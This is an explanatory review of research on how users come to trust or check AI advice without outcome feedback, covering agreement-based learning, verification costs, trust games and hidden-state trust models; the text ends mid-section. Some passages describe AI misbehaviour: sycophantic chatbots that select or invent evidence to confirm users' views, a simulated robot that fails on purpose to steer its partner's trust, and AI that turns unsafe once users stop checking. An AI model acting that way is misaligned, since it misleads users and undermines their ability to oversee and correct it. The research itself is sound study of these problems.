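Someone who asks a chatbot to summarise a contract may never find out whether the summary was right. In most experiments on learning about an AI, participants see the correct answer for free after each trial. Outside such experiments, users often have to judge an AI by how well its answers match their own, or spend time and money finding the correct answer.

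### Agreement as evidence

Suppose the user in the yes/no task is right 70% of the time, and the AI is either 90% or 60% accurate, but the user doesn't know which. If their mistakes are independent, the user and the 90% AI are both right on 63% of cases and both wrong on 3%, so they agree on 66%. With the 60% AI, they agree on 54%. Each agreement therefore multiplies the odds of having the better AI by 66/54, or 1.22, and each disagreement multiplies them by 34/46, or 0.74. The user would learn much more from the correct answer, which would multiply the odds by 1.5 if the AI was right and by 0.25 if it was wrong. On average, the user needs eight to ten comparisons to learn as much as from one correct answer, but each comparison takes almost no effort.

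The rate of agreement is not the AI's accuracy. If the user is right with probability *a* and the AI with probability *b*,

$$P(\text{agree})=ab+(1-a)(1-b)$$

A user who is right 70% of the time agrees with a perfect AI only 70% of the time. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018) point out in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* that someone who mistakes agreement for accuracy can never discover that an adviser is better than they are. A user who knows their own accuracy can solve the formula for *b*, and 66% agreement then gives the AI's true accuracy, 90%. But a user who is right 70% of the time and believes they are right 90% of the time would get 70% from the same formula, so their overconfidence would lead them to underestimate the AI.

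Shared mistakes have the opposite effect. If its errors were independent of the user's, an AI that is right 60% of the time would be wrong on 12 of the user's 30 mistakes in every 100 cases. If it is wrong on 18 of them instead, because both rely on the same evidence, the two agree on 66 cases, as often as the user would agree with an independent AI that is right 90% of the time. An AI inclined to agree with the user can look just as good. If the 60% AI repeats the user's answer in about a quarter of cases and answers independently in the rest, the two again agree on 66% of cases.

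### Confidence in place of feedback

Users can learn more from agreement if they know which of their own answers are likely to be right. The table shows how one comparison changes the odds that a user has the 90% AI rather than the 60% one.

| User's chance of being right on this case | Agreement multiplies the odds by | Disagreement multiplies them by |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.06 | 0.94 |
| 70% | 1.22 | 0.74 |
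| 95% | 1.46 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 1.50 | 0.25 |

In the last row, the user's own answer is as good as feedback. Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people use their confidence in this way when they get no feedback. They compared three simple learning rules. The first counts how often an adviser is right, which requires feedback. The second counts how often the adviser agrees with the person. The third weights each agreement or disagreement by the person's confidence. Under this rule, someone who is 80% sure gives an adviser who disagrees a 20% chance of being right, while the second rule would give zero.

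In three experiments, 142 volunteers judged which of two boxes, shown for a fraction of a second, contained more dots. They rated their confidence, heard an adviser's opinion and could then revise their answer. The advisers were recorded human voices with photographs, not AI systems. About half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the others got no feedback on individual trials.

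In the first experiment, the advisers' mistakes were independent of the participants'. People gave more weight to accurate advisers, and to advisers whose confidence matched their accuracy, whether or not they got feedback. In the second, Pescetelli and Yeung separated accuracy from agreement. One adviser was right 60% of the time but agreed with participants 80% of the time, and another was right 80% of the time but agreed 60% of the time. Without feedback, participants' trust ratings depended on agreement and not on accuracy, but accurate advisers changed participants' answers slightly more (p = 0.05). The confidence rule predicts this, because an accurate adviser tends to disagree when the participant is wrong, and people are usually less confident when they are wrong.

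In the third experiment, each adviser was right 70% of the time, and all of them agreed with participants equally often overall. When participants were right, one adviser agreed more often if the participant was confident, a second agreed more often if the participant was unsure, and a third agreed equally often either way. People without feedback trusted the first adviser more than the third. People with feedback trusted the second more than the first, which makes sense because support is more useful to someone who is unsure. The confidence rule predicted that people without feedback would trust the second adviser least, but they trusted the third least. It predicted their revised confidence barely better than a simple count of agreements did.

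A later set of experiments, *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, partly supports the idea that people use agreement as a substitute for accuracy. Without feedback, people chose advisers who agreed with them, but had no clear preference when one adviser was more accurate and the other agreed with them more often. With feedback, they overwhelmingly chose the more accurate adviser.

### Right answer, wrong reasons

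Some questions that people ask chatbots have no agreed correct answer, so users can judge the reply only by whether it agrees with them. An adviser can agree with the user's decision, the user's reasons, or both. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) showed 121 people eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to miss a close friend's birthday to prepare for work. Three AI advisers replied to each dilemma, using the participant's answers to a questionnaire about their values. One adviser agreed with the decision those values favoured, another with the values but not the decision, and the third with both.

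Participants most often wanted to ask the adviser that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision. They chose it 40% of the time, about eight percentage points more often than the third adviser, which agreed with them on both, so they did not simply trust whoever agreed with them most. When participants considered giving the advisers new tasks, this preference weakened and no adviser was a consistent favourite. The share who wanted none of the advisers rose from 12% for a consultation to 38% for letting the AI act on its own.

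These choices don't measure how likely participants thought an adviser was to be right. Someone who already knows the case for one option may sensibly ask for the case against it. The researchers also inferred each participant's favoured decision from the questionnaire, and some participants may have preferred the other one.

### A chatbot that wants to agree

A chatbot usually reads the user's opinion before replying, and many chatbots tend to endorse it, which researchers call *sycophancy*. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a perfectly rational user talking to a chatbot about a yes/no question. The user starts out considering both answers equally likely. In each of 100 rounds, the user voices an opinion, drawn at random according to their current belief, and the chatbot replies with one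 of two pieces of evidence, each of which points to the truth with probability 60%. An impartial chatbot picks one at random, while a sycophantic one picks, or invents, whatever best supports the opinion the user just voiced.

A user who assumes that the chatbot is impartial multiplies their odds on an answer by 1.5 for each piece of evidence supporting it. Seeing twelve more pieces for the false answer than against it makes them 99% sure of it, which Chandra and colleagues count as a catastrophic spiral. This almost never happened in 10,000 simulated conversations with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half of those with a chatbot that was sycophantic in every round.

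Preventing the chatbot from inventing evidence helps but does not solve the problem. When the user voices the false opinion, at least one of the two true pieces of evidence supports it 64% of the time, so a chatbot that can only select which true evidence to show can usually still support that opinion. If it does so in every round, a user whose belief in the truth drops below about 29% will on average come to believe it even less.

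Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how often, while still trying to answer the original question. This user spiraled far less. The risk was still higher than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, but it fell when sycophancy was more frequent and so easier to notice. A chatbot that selected true evidence was more dangerous for this user than one that invented evidence, probably because selection is harder to detect.

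These are simulations, but *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) tested a similar prediction on people. In its model, the AI produces examples that fit whatever rule the user has in mind, and the user treats them as a fair sample. If 100 users each give a wrong rule a 70% probability, about 70 of them end up almost certain of it, so users grow more confident without the group getting any closer to the truth.

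In the experiment, 557 people tried to discover a rule for sets of three numbers, starting from 2-4-6. The rule was that all the numbers were even. After each guess, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave them another set that fitted the rule.

| How the AI chose its examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
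| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction on examples | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The chatbot with no special instruction had about the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. This fits the model, though Batista and Griffiths did not ask participants how they thought the AI chose its examples. They measured people's confidence in their own guesses, not their trust in the AI, so it would take a separate test to find out whether people come to trust an AI more because it agrees with them.

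### When a check is worth its cost

Users who can't rely on agreement can pay for the truth, by looking up a source or asking an expert. Let *p* be the user's trust in an answer, *L* the loss if they act on a wrong one, and *k* the cost of a check that always reveals and fixes a mistake. The user should check when

$$(1-p)\,L>k\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p<1-\frac{k}{L}$$

If a mistake costs 100 units and a check costs 5, the user should stop checking once trust exceeds 95%. If the check catches only half of all mistakes, it is worth less, and the limit falls to 90%.

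This rule treats each answer separately, but a check can also help with later decisions. Suppose a user is 90% sure that an AI is right on 99% of cases, and otherwise believes it is right on only 80%. Trust is then 97.1%. An unchecked answer loses 2.9 units on average and a check takes 5, so checking loses 2.1 units more on this answer alone. However, there is a 2.9% chance that the check will find a mistake. Trust would then fall to 86%, and the user would begin to check every answer, saving about 9 units a case. The first check is therefore worthwhile if eight or more cases are still to come.

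Users who ignore this future value can get stuck trusting an unreliable AI. Suppose someone follows the simple rule and starts with 90% trust and a prior worth 10 observations. After 11 right answers in a row, their trust reaches 95.2% and they stop checking. An AI that is right only 80% of the time starts with such a run for about 9% of users. Those users now lose an average of 20 units a case, compared with 5 for checking, and no longer collect the evidence that would change their minds. Distrust does less lasting harm here because distrustful users keep checking, although someone who stops using the AI altogether can get stuck distrusting it. Users who trust too much can still recover if mistakes come to light in some other way, but they may not trace a loss back to an answer they accepted months ago.

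People seem to check more after seeing an automated aid make mistakes, as Bahner and colleagues found in 2008. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) builds on that result to argue that a perfectly reliable assistant may leave people worse at judging for themselves, because they have less reason to check and, in this theory, checking is how they learn. If so, they also become worse at judging an AI by whether it agrees with them. When the user's own accuracy falls from 70% to 60%, an agreement multiplies the odds that the AI is the better one by only 1.12. The theory rests on a process model and a simulation.

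### Seeing only some of the outcomes

A doctor who orders a biopsy finds out whether the patient has cancer, but one who sends the patient home may not. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, De Véricourt and Gurkan model a doctor who has their own reading and a machine's recommendation for each patient. The machine is either better or worse than the doctor. The doctor knows how accurate each type of machine would be, but not which type this one is. They make the best choice for each patient given their current belief about the machine, and update that belief only after ordering a biopsy. De Véricourt and Gurkan call this *verification bias*.

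Suppose, using invented numbers, that the doctor correctly diagnoses 80% of patients with cancer and 80% of those without. The machine is either a better kind that correctly diagnoses 90% of each group or a worse kind that correctly diagnoses 70%. One patient in five has cancer, and missing a cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The doctor should then follow the machine if they think it is more likely than not to be the better kind, and otherwise follow their own reading.

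Now suppose the machine is the better kind and the doctor follows it. A biopsy that finds cancer multiplies the odds that the machine is the better kind by 90/70, or 1.29, and one that finds none multiplies them by 10/30, or 0.33. For every 100 patients, the machine recommends biopsies for 18 with cancer and 8 without. The 8 unnecessary biopsies outweigh the 18 useful ones, so the doctor's trust falls even though the machine is better. Once trust is below 50%, the doctor goes back to their own readings. They order biopsies for some patients the machine would have sent home, see that it was usually right, and regain their trust. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this cycle never ends.

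The outcome depends on how common the cases that need action are. With the same accuracies, and costs that make only the better machine worth following, their formulas give

| Share of cases that need action | If the machine is better | If the machine is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | The user wavers for ever | The user learns this |
| 33% to 65% | The user learns this | The user learns this |
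| Above 65% | The user learns this | The user may become certain it is better |

The doctor in the first row has no prejudice against machines. An observer who saw the doctor overrule a better machine year after year might still attribute this to algorithm aversion. ESMT Berlin (2023), the business school where both researchers work, makes this point in its account of the study.

However, the doctor ignores useful information. In the example, a better machine recommends a biopsy for 26% of patients and a worse one for 38%, so counting the recommendations would help to tell the machines apart. Counting how often the machine agrees with the doctor, including on patients who go home, would also help. A doctor who knew and used all these figures would eventually learn which machine they had. Real doctors seldom know them, so the problem may persist in practice, but de Véricourt and Gurkan offer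 only proofs, with no observations of people.

### The trust-or-check game

In the models so far, the AI's quality doesn't depend on whether anyone checks it. In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) let developers respond to their users. They define trust as a behaviour, checking less often, rather than as a belief. In this they follow *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025), which applied the same definition to games between equals.

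Developers offer either safe or unsafe AI for ten rounds. Some users always adopt it and never check, and some never adopt it. Others check every round and stop using an AI that proves unsafe. A fourth group also starts by checking every round and stops if the AI proves unsafe, but after seeing three safe rounds it checks a quarter of the time. Against a safe developer, this group's expected number of checks falls from 10 to 4.75. A fifth group checks less often after repeated unsafe behaviour.

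In the main simulations, adoption is worth 4 units a round to the developer, safety costs 0.5, and the penalty for unsafe AI is 0.1. With users who never check, a developer earns 3.9 a round from unsafe AI and 3.5 from safe AI. With users who check, a developer earns 3.9 from unsafe AI once and then nothing, an average of 0.39 a round. If everyone adopts at first, safe AI is therefore more profitable as long as at least about 11% of users check. But users who never check benefit from others' checking without the effort, so checking tends to die out, and developers can then profit from unsafe AI.

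Bashir and colleagues find three stable long-run outcomes:

- Nobody adopts and developers offer unsafe AI, which is stable if unsafe AI harms users.
- Everyone adopts unsafe AI, which is stable if it still benefits users somewhat and the penalty is less than the cost of safety.
- Everyone adopts safe AI, which is stable if the penalty exceeds the cost of safety.

The first and third outcomes can both be stable under the same conditions, so where a society ends up may depend on where it starts. Low checking costs help it reach the third. In one set of simulations, developers settled on safe AI when checks cost little, alternated between safe and unsafe AI at a cost of 0.5 units per check, and mostly abandoned safety at a cost of 1. The penalty in these simulations was lower than the cost of safety, so low checking costs may only have delayed the collapse of safety. Safety survived higher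 checking costs when the simulated users and developers learned by trial and error and kept experimenting, because some users always kept checking.

The game leaves out a developer who offers safe AI until users stop checking, then switches to unsafe AI. Trust would be most dangerous in that case, and occasional checks would be most valuable.

These simulations include no real people. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), the closest behavioural test, also uses AI systems as participants. In its game, each check costs a coin and a missed error can be fatal. The agents checked a reliable partner far less than one with no track record, but a single early failure largely prevented this reduction. No one has tested whether human users and AI companies follow the dynamics of the larger game.

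### What feedback does to trust

If users do learn the outcomes, they may trust an AI more without using it much better. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, asked 1,511 people to predict whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. Participants first answered alone, then revised their answers after seeing the predictions of an AI that was better at the task. Some also saw which factors influenced the AI's predictions, some learned the outcome after each couple, and others got both or neither.

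The researchers measured reliance by the *weight of advice*, the share of the distance to the AI's prediction that a person moves:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final prediction}-\text{first prediction}}{\text{AI's prediction}-\text{first prediction}}$$

Someone who goes from 40% to 50% after the AI predicts 60% gives the AI's prediction a weight of 0.5. Feedback raised this weight more, and more reliably, than explanations did, but predictions became only slightly more accurate. Some people who got feedback moved past the AI's prediction (a weight above 1), and others moved away from it (a negative weight). When people followed the AI and then saw that their own first prediction was closer to the outcome, they relied on the AI significantly less for later couples and often went against it.

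Feedback doesn't always raise trust. In Pescetelli and Yeung's experiments, it left average trust about the same but changed which advisers people trusted. In the speed-dating study, the AI was good, but the outcomes made that hard for participants to discover. If a couple has a 60% chance of wanting a second date, an AI that predicts 60% is exactly right, yet a participant who said 40% will look more accurate four times out of ten. Participants saw only ten scored outcomes, too few for these chance effects to average out.

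## Trust as a hidden state inferred from behaviour

In the learning models, two users who start with the same prior and see the same results end up with the same trust. Real users vary more, and an AI that adapts to its user can't ask for a trust rating after every answer. Some researchers therefore treat trust as a *hidden state*. Experience moves the state up or down, partly at random, and the state affects how likely the user is to rely on the AI. The researcher observes the user's experience and choices and infers the state from them.

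### A two-state example

A *hidden Markov model* puts the user in one of a few states, and the next state depends only on the current one and on what has just happened. In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) fitted a model with high-trust and low-trust states to data from 33 students supervising a simulated robot that collected objects from grocery shelves. On each of 71 trials, the robot either asked for help or tried to pick up an object itself. If it tried, the student could let it continue or take over. The robot succeeded with 97% of easy objects and 75% of hard ones, which had obstacles in front of them.

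The model needs three kinds of probability. For hard objects, the estimates were

- an 82% chance that a student starts with high trust,
- a 94% chance of letting the robot try if trust is high, and 43% if it is low,
- after a success, a 64% chance that low trust becomes high (high trust stays high), and after a failure, a 33% chance that high trust becomes low and a 12% chance that low trust becomes high.

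Suppose a student takes over on the first trial, which has a hard object. A student with high trust would do this 6% of the time and one with low trust 57% of the time, so by Bayes' rule

$$P(\text{high}\mid\text{takes over})=\frac{0.82\times0.06}{0.82\times0.06+0.18\times0.57}\approx0.32$$

The experience then affects the trust state. Mangalindan and colleagues count a takeover as a bad experience, so the failure probabilities apply. The chance of high trust on the next trial is therefore 0.32 × 0.67 + 0.68 × 0.12, or about 30%. The table shows the same calculation for all three possible events.

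| First trial, hard object | Chance of high trust, after the choice | After the outcome | Chance of relying on the next hard object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student lets the robot try, and it succeeds | 91% | 97% | 92% |
| Student lets the robot try, and it fails | 91% | 62% | 75% |
| Student takes over | 32% | 30% | 58% |

A choice reveals trust only if people with high and low trust choose differently. Students with low trust still let the robot try 97% of the easy objects, so that choice revealed almost nothing about their trust. Failing with an easy object damaged trust more than failing with a hard one, and turned high trust into low 71% of the time. Dreyfuss and Raux found a similar pattern for chatbots that fail easy questions. The estimates for the low-trust state are rough, probably because students were seldom in it. For instance, the 64% chance of recovering trust has a standard error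 of 27 percentage points.

Mangalindan and colleagues then used the model to decide when the robot should ask for help. The best policy was to ask with every hard object unless the chance of high trust was above 73%. With 18 new people, a robot using this policy had a median score of 84, compared with 69 for one that never asked. Luck probably contributed to the 84, because under the scoring rules the expected score was only about 81 even for a robot that nobody interrupted. The experiment didn't include a robot that asked for help with every hard object, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from tracking trust.

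### Three states and 245 people

Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, applied the method to advice from an AI. They asked 245 online participants to judge from short profiles whether each of 20 people earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw the AI's prediction with each profile, made a decision and immediately learned whether they were correct. The AI was right 15 times out of 20. A correct decision earned 10 points, and a wrong one lost 5 points in one group and 20 in the other.

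Their model has the same three parts as the robot example, but each probability now depends on more information:

$$P(z_1\mid x_1,o),\qquad P(z_t\mid z_{t-1},x_t,e_{t-1}),\qquad P(\text{accept}\mid z_t,x_t,e_{t-1})$$

*z*<sub>t</sub> is the trust state on task *t*, *x*<sub>t</sub> is the profile and the stakes, and *o* is the participant's background. The feedback *e*<sub>t−1</sub> records whether the AI was right on the previous task and whether the participant had accepted its answer. Li and colleagues tried models with two to six states and chose three using a standard criterion that penalises complexity.

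They compared the model with five others:

- logistic regression, gradient-boosted trees and a neural network with memory, all of which predict the choice directly,
- a cost-benefit model adapted from Wang and colleagues,
- a model in which trust follows a fixed formula from earlier work on human-machine trust.

Of the six models, the hidden Markov model best predicted the choices of people whose data was not used in fitting. It also came closest to the actual rates of reliance after each kind of feedback. The fixed formula sometimes predicted the share of people who would accept the AI's answer on a given task just as well, but it was significantly worse at predicting individual choices.

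Li and colleagues then removed parts of the model to see which ones mattered. Predictions got significantly worse when they removed the feedback from either the changes of state or the acceptance probabilities. Removing the profile and the stakes from the acceptance probabilities made no significant difference, which suggests that these affect reliance mainly through the hidden state. The high-penalty group, who had more at stake, were also 1.6 to 4.3 percentage points more likely to stay in the same state.

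### Emotion or calculation?

Li and colleagues describe trust as an emotion and present their model as an alternative to cost-benefit calculation. In their hidden Markov model, each state has its own probability that the user accepts the AI's output, which the researcher estimates from the data. The model doesn't assume that the user estimates the AI's chance of being right or weighs the payoffs.

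The hidden-state model's better predictions are weak evidence that emotion drives reliance, because mathematically the hidden state could equally be a belief about the AI's accuracy. The comparison was also unfair to the cost-benefit model, which estimated the AI's chance of being right only from its past results and ignored what the participant thought of the profile. As in the loan experiment of Wang and colleagues, a model without the person's own judgement has little chance of predicting rejections. A fairer comparison would have given both models the same information about the profile and the participant.

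### The robotics models

Robotics researchers had been inferring trust from behaviour for years, and one of their models combines a hidden state with a cost-benefit calculation.

Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek introduced OPTIMo, short for Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model, in 2015. Xu (2016), in *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*, describes it in detail and tests it on 21 people supervising a simulated drone that followed coastlines and roads. Trust is a number *t* between 0 and 1. It changes every few seconds with the drone's performance *p*, which is 1 if the drone is working and 0 if it is failing:

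$$\text{expected }t_k=t_{k-1}+\omega_b+\omega_p\,p_k+\omega_d\,(p_k-p_{k-1})$$

Actual trust varies randomly around this value. The chance that the supervisor takes over is a logistic function of trust, the latest change in trust, and any outside reason to intervene, such as a new route. Supervisors also pressed buttons to report gaining or losing trust, and rated their trust after each session. The model uses all of this evidence and learns separate weights for each supervisor.

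In the model fitted to one supervisor, trust rose by 0.0064 for every three seconds of good performance, fell by 0.0118 when the drone began to fail, and fell by 0.0089 for every further three seconds of failure. Trained on this person's first five sessions, the model correctly predicted whether they were intervening 72% of the time in the next five. Its typical error in predicting their trust ratings was 0.09.

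Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, gave a robot a model of its partner's trust and let it plan ahead. A person and a robot cleared three bottles, a can and a wine glass from a table, and the person could stop the robot from picking up any of them. The person's trust *θ* determines a belief *b*<sub>j</sub> that the robot will succeed with object *j*, and that belief enters an expected utility:

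$$b_j=S(\gamma_j\theta+\eta_j),\qquad P(\text{let it try})=S\big(b_j\,r_j^{\text{success}}+(1-b_j)\,r_j^{\text{fail}}\big)$$

*S* is the logistic function, *r* is the payoff, and taking over is worth zero. The penalty was 9 points for breaking the glass and nothing for dropping a bottle, so even a distrustful person should let the robot take the bottles.

Using data from 222 people, Chen and colleagues found that this model fitted better than one in which beliefs never changed (log-likelihood −153.4 versus −156.4). But it has at least three more parameters. The Akaike information criterion, a common way to penalise complexity, subtracts one unit of log-likelihood for each, which cancels the gain.

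The planning was more successful. The robot that tracked trust moved the bottles first and left the glass until last, while the other robot began with the glass because it was worth the most. In an experiment where 201 people watched videos of the robot, they took over 31% less often for the glass and 54% less often for the can when the robot tracked trust, and scores were significantly higher. An experiment with a real robot and 20 people gave similar results. But a robot with a fixed rule to leave the glass until last might have done just as well.

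Chen and colleagues also simulated a robot that was likely to drop the glass. If its partner seemed too trusting, the robot deliberately failed with the bottles so that the partner would step in before it reached the glass. This robot scored better than one designed to maximise its partner's trust.

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, predicted trust ratings without using people's choices at all. Their model is the Beta-Binomial tally with different weights for good and bad news. Each success adds *w*<sub>s</sub> to one side of the tally, and each failure adds *w*<sub>f</sub> to the other. If a machine is right with probability *r*, trust eventually settles at

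$$\frac{r\,w_s}{r\,w_s+(1-r)\,w_f}$$

If successes and failures carry equal weight, trust settles at the AI's true accuracy. For most people in the data, though, failures carried more weight. If a failure counts two and a half times as much as a success, trust in an 80%-accurate AI settles at about 62%, however long the user works with it.

The data came from 39 people who rated their trust in threat-detecting drones after each of 100 trials. Guo and Yang estimated each person's weights from their first ten ratings and every tenth one after that, with help from the other participants' data. Their model's average error was 0.072 on a scale of 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for an older time-series model and 0.139 for a version of OPTIMo. But they had removed OPTIMo's main evidence, people's interventions, to make the three models comparable. They also didn't compare their model with simply repeating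 a person's last rating, which might do well because most people's trust settled.

The model fitted most participants, but there were some "oscillators", whose trust swung unpredictably, and some "disbelievers", who reported low trust throughout. *TIP* (2023) later extended the approach to teams in which people also learn from each other's trust in a robot, and *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) extended it to updates at every moment of a task.

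### Adapting assistance to trust

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), first released in 2025, extended the idea of adapting to a person's trust from robots to AI advice. Each participant answered 30 questions. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from their symptoms. For each question, participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and confidence and could change their own answer. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

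Trust ratings predicted what people did on the next question. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

The researchers therefore changed the AI's behaviour when trust was very low or very high. The AI gave reasons for its answer if the person's last trust rating was below 5, and reasons the answer might be wrong if the rating was above 8. In those cases, the changes reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and raised the accuracy of final decisions by up to 20%. Giving the same explanations every time generally helped less. Making people wait ten seconds before deciding also reduced over-reliance when trust was high, but a message that the AI was "thinking" did not help when trust was low.

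Most of these experiments used a simulated AI. The researchers also tested both kinds of explanation with a real but fairly weak language model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Each group had 30 people. The figures cover only questions on which the person and the AI initially disagreed.

| | No adaptation | Adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Correct AI answers rejected, when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong AI answers accepted, when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
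| Correct final decisions, when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

The explanations can change trust, so the low-trust moments in the two groups may have come from different kinds of people. The rule also treats high trust as a problem even if the AI deserves it.

All of these adaptations depended on people reporting their trust after every question. Srinivasan and Thomason separately tested whether an AI could estimate it from recent outcomes instead. One of their formulas keeps a running score *τ* between −1 and 1:

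$$\tau_0=0,\qquad \tau_t=r\,(2a_t-1)+(1-r)\,\tau_{t-1}$$

where *a*<sub>t</sub> is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. This is the delta rule on a different scale. With *r* = 0.2, for example, two right answers raise the score to 0.36 and a mistake then lowers it to 0.09.

The researchers chose *r* using 45 sessions and tested the formula on 30 others. Its scores had a correlation of 0.434 with reported trust, accounting for about a fifth of the variation. A regression model reached 0.509, but none of the methods could reliably detect moments of low or high trust. The formula gives the same score to everyone who has seen the same results, so it doesn't account for people who are trusting or sceptical from the start. Guo and Yang's model does better partly because it keeps receiving each person's ratings. No one has yet shown that these explanations would help if an estimate like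 *τ* were used to decide when to give them.

### Is the hidden state trust?

Researchers often treat reliance as trust behaviour, as *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) points out, with the model of Li and colleagues as one of its examples. Li and colleagues named their states low, medium and high trust according to how often people in each state accepted the AI's answer. They didn't compare the states with trust ratings, and one result fits the names badly. People in the low state who accepted the AI's answer were 23 percentage points less likely to move up to the medium state if the answer turned out to be right than if it turned out to be wrong. Trust should respond the other way round. (The paper gives no margin of error for this figure, and people in the low state may not have accepted many answers.)

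Other changes in a user can look like changes in trust. If a user's trust in the AI stays at 80% while their self-confidence falls from 85% to 70%, they will start to follow the AI, and a model that leaves out self-confidence will show a rise in trust. The feedback in the income task could easily have this effect, because anyone who rejected a correct prediction learned both that the AI was right and that they were wrong. Greater caution can also look like lower trust.

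Habit is another possible explanation, since people who tend to repeat their last choice will appear to be in a stable state. In Li and colleagues' model, the feedback includes the participant's previous choice, so the feedback's direct effect on the next decision may be partly habit. Tired people may also accept more answers to save effort.

Mangalindan and colleagues checked their model by asking people to rate their trust after each shelf, and found that the model's median estimate rose with the rating. They conclude that the hidden state matches self-reported trust. However, their formula for updating the estimate uses only experiences, counting takeovers as bad ones, and leaves out the Bayesian revision after each choice. The match may therefore show only that the robot's successes and failures affect ratings, which a simple tally of them would also predict.

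In other experiments, trust ratings and behaviour did not vary together. When participants in Xu's drone study repeated the same flights, their trust ratings changed significantly but the rate at which they took over did not. In the table-clearing experiments, people took over less often from the robot that tracked trust, but their average trust ratings were not significantly different. People often leave their ratings unchanged after new evidence, which might explain the table-clearing result but can't explain the drone result, where the ratings did change.

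A better test would change one possible cause at a time and see whether the estimated state moves:

| Change during the experiment | Should move the estimate if it reflects |
|---|---|
| A new AI with an unknown record replaces the old one | Trust |
| People learn how accurate they are without the AI | Self-confidence |
| The computer sometimes makes the choice for them, at random | Habit |
| People take a rest | Fatigue |

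The third test requires showing people whether the AI was right, whichever choice the computer made. Their experience of the AI would then be the same on average, and only the last action would differ. The first test is harder to interpret, because a new AI might also make people pay more attention. Reintroducing the same AI under its old name should renew attention without erasing its record, which would help to separate the effect of attention from the effect of having no record.

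Researchers could also run an easier check on existing data by fitting a model with no hidden state, which predicts each choice from the AI's full record, the person's previous choice and the number of tasks completed. If this model predicts new people's choices as well as the hidden-state model does, the hidden state isn't needed to explain them. If the hidden state still improves the predictions, researchers could ask people to bet on whether the AI will be right in cases where they have no decision to make. The hidden state should predict those bets if it reflects trust, but not if it reflects habit or fatigue.

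## Measuring reliance against a rational benchmark

A model that tracks a user's trust can help predict when they will follow an AI, but it can't determine whether they should. To judge that, most experimenters compare each choice with the correct answer, which doesn't distinguish people who chose sensibly but were unlucky from people who chose badly. Guo and colleagues instead compare people with a rational decision-maker who sees the same evidence and also doesn't know the answer.

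### Sensible choices that count as mistakes

Under the usual definition of appropriate reliance, accepting a wrong AI answer is over-reliance and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 10 used this definition. On a yes/no task, it makes appropriate reliance the same as final accuracy, because a choice counts as appropriate exactly when the final answer is correct.

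In the yes/no task, the user is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree in 38 of every 100 cases, and the AI is right in 24 of those. A user who knows only these averages should therefore always follow the AI. Under the usual definition, this user over-relies on the AI in 20 cases: 14 in which their own answer was right and six in which both were wrong.

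*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this outcome-graded reliance. In its example, an AI gives the same advice on two identical loan applications. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so by this standard accepting the advice was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other. Someone who is right 60% of the time would also be at fault for following an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, if the AI happened to err.

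Outcome grading can also be too generous. Suppose a task has 1,000 possible answers, and an AI is right in 10% of cases but explains itself so well that people can always tell when it is right. With the AI, Avery's accuracy rises from 80% to 82% and Blake's from 50% to 55%. Both have almost perfect outcome-graded reliance, because rejecting a wrong AI answer counts as appropriate even if the person's own answer is also wrong. Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance, under which people should accept the AI's answer when they can expect it to be better than their own.

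Another 10 of the reviewed experiments used two newer measures. Relative AI reliance is how often users switch to the AI's answer when only the AI is right, and relative self-reliance is how often they keep their own answer when only they are right. Like the reliance level, both leave out cases where the user and the AI agree from the start, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the same reason for doing so. But both measures still depend on hindsight, so the user who sensibly follows the AI every time gets 100% for relative AI reliance and 0% for relative self-reliance.

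A higher score for appropriate reliance does not necessarily mean better judgment. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), appropriate reliance rose from 61.8% to 66.9% when participants saw explanations and separate advice for each type of data, as well as the AI's overall advice. They followed the AI more often but did not get better at telling good advice from bad. The published figures imply that the AI was right about 75% of the time, so someone who always accepted its advice would have outscored every group.

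### Four scores to compare

Guo and colleagues treat the final decision as a choice between the user's first answer and the AI's. They then compare four average scores, measured in the task's payoff units.

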